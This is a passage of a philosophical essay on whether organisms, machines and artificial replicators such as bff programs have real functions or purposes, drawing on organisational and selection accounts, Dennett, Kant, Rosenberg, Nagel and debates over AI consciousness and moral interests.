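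Daisyworld comes close to meeting the three conditions for organisational functions. White daisies help keep the climate suitable for daisies, that climate allows more white daisies to grow, and black daisies contribute in a different way. Cooling the planet could then be a function of white petals, but it wouldn't be a selected effect. Under a bright Sun, white daisies outcompete black ones because their colour keeps *them* cool. Cooling the rest of the planet helps black daisies too, so it can't explain the white daisies' advantage.

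The daisies regulate the climate because Watson and Lovelock chose colours and temperatures that make this happen. If white daisies grew best in the cold, they could spread and cool the planet further until nothing grew. In *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, Boyle et al. (2025) simulated competing versions of the cycles that move chemical elements between living things and their surroundings. They argue that selection for persistence can act on such cycles even though the cycles don't replicate. But they acknowledge that local natural selection will often favour traits that destabilise the climate.

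Some supporters of the organisational account now apply it to the Earth. Moreno, El-Hani and Saborido (2026), in *From geochemical to biogeochemical cycles*, argue that the account must include the ecological and chemical processes that sustain organisms, and they propose criteria for distinguishing closure from mere feedback. *Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* places closure in the organisation that the planet's cycles form together, rather than in any single cycle. On this wider view, oxygen might have a function in a system that includes the plants and plankton that make it. For an animal alone, oxygen is useful but has no function, because the animal doesn't make it.

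### Maintaining oneself or making copies

Self-maintenance and replication usually occur together in living things, which makes it hard to tell which of them gives parts their functions. A few cases separate them:

| Case | Maintains itself? | Makes copies that inherit differences? |
|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
| Millikan's double, before it has children | Yes | No |
| Virus particle | No | Yes, inside a cell |
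| Bff replicator | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |

(One flame can light another candle, but the new flame's size and colour depend on the new wick and wax.)

A definition of function based on replication easily excludes the flame, but it also excludes the double's heart. One based on self-maintenance includes the heart but does not easily cover viruses or bff replicators. A bff tape doesn't repair itself, and an outside interpreter runs it. Its copying loop has an organisational function only if one treats the whole population as the system, as Saborido and colleagues did with donkeys.

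Replication better explains how complicated parts came to exist, because selection can accumulate small improvements over many generations. But a man who will never have children still needs his kidneys, so self-maintenance better explains why a broken part matters to the individual that has it.

The choice of account also affects when purpose began. Agüera y Arcas thinks loops of reactions may have run in undersea vents before there were genes. If function requires inherited copying, nothing in those loops would have had a function. On the organisational account, function could have begun there, once a loop made its own catalysts or walls and depended on them to keep going.

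## Does purpose belong to things, or to those who use and describe them?

In the Antikythera text, Agüera y Arcas calls computers "certainly purposive", because otherwise nobody could describe them as broken or buggy. But when a phone stops making calls, its owner is worse off, and it's hard to see how the phone itself could be. Calling the phone broken shows that someone has a standard for it, but not that the standard belongs to the phone.

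### Borrowed purposes

The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in 1986 that a machine's goals are derivative, whereas a living thing's are original. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, explains the difference with a car, which carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air. Carrying people is its function only because people want that from it. If everyone disappeared, nothing about the car would make transport its function rather than noise. A lion would still have survival as an end, regardless of who else gained or lost by it. But an individual user doesn't decide an artefact's function. A driver who uses a car to intimidate cyclists doesn't make that the car's function, which depends on what its designers intended or how people generally use it.

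Agüera y Arcas replies by counting people and their technology as one system, which does reproduce. The number of phones grows every year, and though phones need people to make them, a virus also needs something else to copy it. He dates this partnership to the steam engine, which burned coal for energy much as an animal uses food. The human population has since grown from about one billion to eight billion, and people now depend on machines almost as much as machines depend on them.

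If phones are like organs of this larger system, however, their purposes are still borrowed. Moosavi points out that a heart's purpose is borrowed too, since the heart pumps for the organism's benefit, not its own. The reply therefore shows only that a borrowed purpose can be real, since nobody doubts that hearts are for pumping just because the rest of the body benefits.

In 1987, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example in which a machine's purpose changes while the machine stays the same. An American drinks machine contains a device that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. The owner ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin triggers the same state. Accepting a quarter-balboa would be a mistake in New York, but it is correct once Panamanians have chosen the machine to take their own coins. Accepting an American quarter is then the mistake, though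 nobody could discover this by examining the device.

Dennett thought that human purposes are borrowed as well. He imagined someone who wants to spend four centuries frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder never foresaw. If its purposes are only borrowed from the builder, whose survival it serves, then ours are borrowed from our genes, since natural selection shaped bodies that get genes copied.

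One answer is that the source of a purpose doesn't determine whose purpose it is. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler point out that parents may shape a child's ambitions, yet the ambitions are still the child's. This argument defends human purposes well, but it applies equally to Dennett's robot. To exclude the robot, Taylor would need some other difference between it and us.

### Do things with functions have interests?

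This matters in ethics because some philosophers, called biocentrists, think we should consider the interests of every living thing, including trees and fungi. Trees presumably can't want anything, so biocentrists often appeal to function. Roots are for absorbing water, so watering a tree is good for it. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls it a "central dogma" of environmental ethics that organisms have a good of their own and artefacts don't.

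Basl and Sandler argued in 2013 that the appeal to function undermines this dogma. Their argument, in outline, is:

1. Past selection for an effect gives an organism that effect as an end.
2. A thing with ends benefits from achieving them, so it has a good of its own.
3. People also select the parts of artefacts for their effects.
4. So artefacts have a good of their own too.

A biocentrist could reject step 4 by insisting on natural selection, or by excluding anything that people made for their own use. Basl and Sandler reply that either restriction would exclude organisms that have interests. Biologists can now engineer organisms much as engineers design machines, and it would be odd if a bacterium had no interests merely because people designed it. Farmers breed sheep for their own purposes, but breaking a sheep's legs is still bad for the sheep.

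Most people find it absurd to say that a knife has interests, and some critics conclude that trees have none either. Basl accepts that knives have interests but denies that those interests matter morally. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy the remaining machines before she dies. She seems to have no duty to spare them. Basl draws the same conclusion about the interests of plants and other organisms that can't feel, so he rejects biocentrism.

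Moosavi agrees about the last woman but notes that the case doesn't show *why* she has no duty. The machines may have interests that don't matter, or they may have none. Moosavi prefers the second explanation. She rejects step 1 because a history of selection is only a fact about causes, and facts about causes don't imply that anything is good for anyone. She thinks calling something a function already assumes that someone or something benefits from it. People benefit from what a car does, but a tree's roots would have their function even if no one outside the tree benefited, so the beneficiary must be the tree.

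This separates trees from cars, but it makes function a poor foundation for moral status. If we define function by selection or self-maintenance, a thing can have functions without our having any reason to care about it. Defining it by benefit means we have to decide what can benefit before we can say what has functions. For example, no one outside the soup needs a bff program's copying loop to copy, so on Moosavi's view either the program benefits or the loop isn't for anything, and studying the loop won't settle which. Moosavi accepts much of this. She says her argument only brings out commitments people already have, and that whether we owe anything to things with interests is a further question.

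### Function without feeling

Others, including Peter Singer, think that only beings that can feel have interests. On this view, a machine has interests only if it is conscious, and having functions doesn't show that it is. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which means that being the system feels like something.

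The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. Some functions depend on particular materials. A computer that simulates digestion, for example, doesn't digest any food. Brains may also rely on electromagnetic fields, exact timing and chemicals that diffuse between cells, which a digital computer can only approximate. Seth argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life needn't be carbon-based. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he also argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

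Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts this with an essay by Agüera y Arcas and his Google colleague James Manyika, who wrote that "life is inherently computational". They don't claim that AI can be conscious, but if they are right about life, Seth's distinction between life and computation is harder to draw. Seth could answer that even if all life computes, it also does other things, such as metabolising, and that consciousness may depend on these.

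It is unclear which of those things would matter. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly complains that defenders of such views often don't say exactly what animals have that computers lack, or why it matters. These objections weaken the case against conscious machines but give no reason to think machines can be conscious. Either way, we could find that an AI system can break without knowing whether breaking it harms anyone.

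### Purpose as a way of judging

Even the purposes of trees and kidneys might depend on the people who describe them. Kant thought we have to judge organisms as purposive but can't know that they are.

Kant starts from the fact that we usually understand a whole by working out what its parts do. In an organism, the parts also seem to depend on the whole, as his definition of a natural purpose requires. We can picture a whole determining its parts in advance only through a plan, as an architect's drawing determines where the bricks go. So we study an organism as if it followed a plan. But this may reflect only the way human minds work. A different kind of mind might grasp the whole at once and see how it determines the parts without the idea of a plan. We therefore can't claim to know whether there is a plan in nature.

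Kant treats purpose as a guide to research. An anatomist who assumes that nothing in an animal is there in vain will keep asking what each part does. The assumption can be useful even when it is false. Much of the human genome probably does nothing that matters to us, but biologists learned a lot by asking what it was for.

Kant also made a bolder claim, that no human being would ever explain even a blade of grass by natural laws without intention. Darwin's theory of natural selection lets us understand how an organised whole can arise without a plan, because earlier wholes survived and passed on their parts. Researchers have traced this process byte by byte in bff. A follower of Kant could rightly reply that a program running on someone else's computer is much simpler than a plant that builds itself. But Kant's argument depends on such explanations being beyond us in principle, and that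 now looks doubtful. His more modest claim, that looking for purposes is a good way to study organisms, doesn't show that the purposes aren't real.

### A real pattern

Dennett also started from how we describe things, but he drew a different conclusion. Someone can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, but it is far easier to assume that it will ring at seven, as its designer intended. Dennett called this the design stance. For a chess program, it is easier still to take the intentional stance and treat the program as if it wanted to win and knew the rules.

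In 1991, he argued that such descriptions can pick out real patterns. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. By this standard, the change in bff when replicators take over is real, because the soup can then be compressed to about 5% of its original size, according to the Antikythera text. A soup of zeros would shrink even further, so being compressible doesn't show that a pattern has anything to do with purpose. For that, the design stance also has to help us predict what a thing will do.

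Dennett argued that such stances are more than a substitute for calculating what every atom will do. He imagined Martians who can do that calculation watching a stockbroker order shares. They predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but they miss something real unless they also see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

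Agüera y Arcas similarly told Crockett that tables and chairs don't exist at the level of particles, and that people construct them as part of a model that helps them predict their surroundings. Physicists do the same with gases. Temperature appears only when they average over many atoms and ignore their individual paths, so a single atom has none.

The comparison shows that a property can be real without appearing in the laws for single particles. But purpose is less well defined than temperature. In a simple gas, the average kinetic energy of an atom's motion is

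E = (3/2)kT,

so two people who disagree about the temperature can settle the matter with a measurement. No formula relates purpose to the motion of atoms in this way, and the proposed measures of function all depend on someone's choice of task, system or timescale. Agüera y Arcas seems to recognise the gap. He compared his work to the early study of steam engines and told the Poggio Lab that "we have yet to have our Boltzmann of life".

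### An illusion that Darwin removed

In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), the philosopher Alex Rosenberg starts from much the same science and reaches the opposite conclusion, that nothing has a purpose. Random collisions between molecules occasionally produce some that are stable or copy themselves, and natural selection then produces things that look designed. Rosenberg thinks that physics fixes all the facts and contains no purposes, so in his view Darwin explained why there seems to be purpose rather than where it comes from.

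Rosenberg also applies this to people. In his view, brains store information and control behaviour, but no arrangement of neurons is *about* anything, so even our plans aren't about anything. Critics object that he wrote a book to persuade readers of this. He answers that a book can work by rearranging the circuits in its readers' brains.

Another objection is that Darwin's theory may have removed one account of purpose, in which a mind has to intend it, and left purpose itself in place. Similarly, many physicists once thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. They gave up caloric when they explained heat as the motion of molecules, but they didn't conclude that nothing is hot.

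Whether purpose is more like caloric or more like heat depends on what we mean by purpose. If a kidney's purpose is just the effect that explains why animals have kidneys, or what the kidney contributes to the body that maintains it, then kidneys have purposes and Rosenberg is wrong. If having a purpose also means that the kidney *ought* to filter blood, in a sense that goes beyond these causes, he has a stronger case. No account based on selection or self-maintenance has clearly supplied that further "ought".

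### Purpose in the laws of nature

Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, whose account resembled the capacity test) thinks the trouble lies with physics. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that physical laws can't account for consciousness, our ability to reason, or the fact that some things are good or bad. He also thinks a satisfactory theory should make it unsurprising that a universe would produce beings with these features. He considers whether a god intended them but prefers a natural explanation, in which some basic laws favour outcomes such as life and mind.

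Such laws would need physics to leave some outcomes open. Suppose that a mixture of chemicals can go into one of several states, x, with physical probabilities p(x), and let h(x) be the chance that life will later arise from each state. A law that favoured life might change the probabilities to

p′(x) = p(x)h(x) / Σ p(x)h(x).

If physics makes a chemical mixture equally likely to go into state A or state B, but life has a 1% chance of arising from A and a 0.01% chance from B, a law that weighted each state by its chance of leading to life would send the mixture into A 99% of the time, not 50%. Nagel doesn't propose this formula, but it shows that laws favouring life could have measurable effects. Chemists haven't found reactions that favour life in this way, although they could have missed a much weaker bias.

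Agüera y Arcas can sound close to Nagel when he writes that existing laws don't account for life, purpose or minds, and borrows a poet's image of a force that "drives all atoms, not just the ones we presume to be alive". But his own experiment weakens the case for new, purposive laws as an explanation of replicators. The rules of bff contain nothing that favours copying as an outcome, yet replicators often took over. The experiment doesn't answer Nagel's main argument, which concerns consciousness and reason, because nobody supposes that a 64-byte program has either.

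### Who made the laws?

Another response to Agüera y Arcas is that his argument supports a designer. Mind Matters' *Life is computation?* argues that computers need intelligent programmers, so if cells are computers far more complex than ours, a much greater mind must have designed them. Bff is a counterexample to the claim that every program needs a programmer because, although people wrote its interpreter, its replicators came from random bytes.

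A stronger version of the argument concerns the laws of the universe. The Antikythera text says that life couldn't evolve if those laws didn't allow computation, and adds that "luckily" they do. Someone could reasonably ask whether luck is a good enough explanation.

Laws that allow computation may not be very special. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that a programming language needs only a way to change state and a way to make what happens next depend on that state. Chemistry has both, since a reaction changes what is in the mixture, and some reactions go at a useful speed only when a catalyst is present. Even very simple rules can be enough. In the most basic kind of cellular automaton, each cell is on or off and responds only to itself and its two neighbours. Of the 256 possible rules, at least four can carry out any computation: Rule 110 and the versions made by mirroring it, swapping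 on and off, or doing both.

This answers only part of the argument. The absence of replicators in SUBLEQ showed that being able to compute isn't enough, so we still need to explain why our laws also make copying possible within the time available. We would need that explanation even if we couldn't have found ourselves in any other kind of universe. The philosopher John Leslie made this point with the example of someone who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The survivor couldn't have noticed being dead, but should still wonder why they all missed.

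In terms of probability, learning that our laws, L, permit life multiplies the odds in favour of a designer by

P(L given a designer) / P(L without one).

Nobody knows either number. We know how often trained marksmen miss, but we have only one universe and no record of how often different laws occur. We also don't know what a designer would want. A designer who wanted living things could have made them directly, without laws that let them evolve.

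Design also has trouble explaining where purpose came from, because a designer who chose the laws of nature for a reason would already have had a purpose. A believer may reply that explanations have to stop somewhere and that God is the right place. But stopping at the laws is just as justified, unless there is an independent reason to think that they need an explanation and God doesn't. Why such laws exist may remain a mystery either way. Even if someone did choose them, natural selection could still explain why kidneys are for filtering blood.

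### What breaking things can decide

Kant, Dennett, Rosenberg and Nagel could all watch a surgeon remove most of a patient's kidney tissue and agree that the blood was no longer clean. They would disagree about how to describe what had happened:

| Position | What the damage shows |
|---|---|
| Kant | We have to think of filtering as the kidney's purpose in order to study it, but can't know that it is |
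| Dennett | Assuming that kidneys are for filtering lets us predict which damage will matter |
| Rosenberg | The kidney used to filter blood and now doesn't, but it hasn't failed at anything |
| Nagel | The kidney has stopped filtering, and any deeper purpose lies in the laws that led to life |

The test gives some support to Dennett's view, the one that relies on successful prediction. The palindromic bff replicator has 48 filler bytes. Each can be changed to any of 244 other values that are neither zero nor an instruction, which makes 11,712 possible single-byte changes. Someone who knows how the program copies itself can predict in one sentence that none of these changes will stop the copying. A Martian who knew only the rules would have to work through them one at a time.

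Rosenberg can accept all of those predictions, since they concern only causes and effects. They would also hold for an identical program that a random generator had just produced. So once investigators agree on which capacity to test, breaking things can show that a pattern is real, but not that losing the capacity is a failure. If a blow to Dennett's drinks machine made it reject American quarters while still accepting quarter-balboas, an owner in New York would call it broken, while an owner in Panama would think it worked better.
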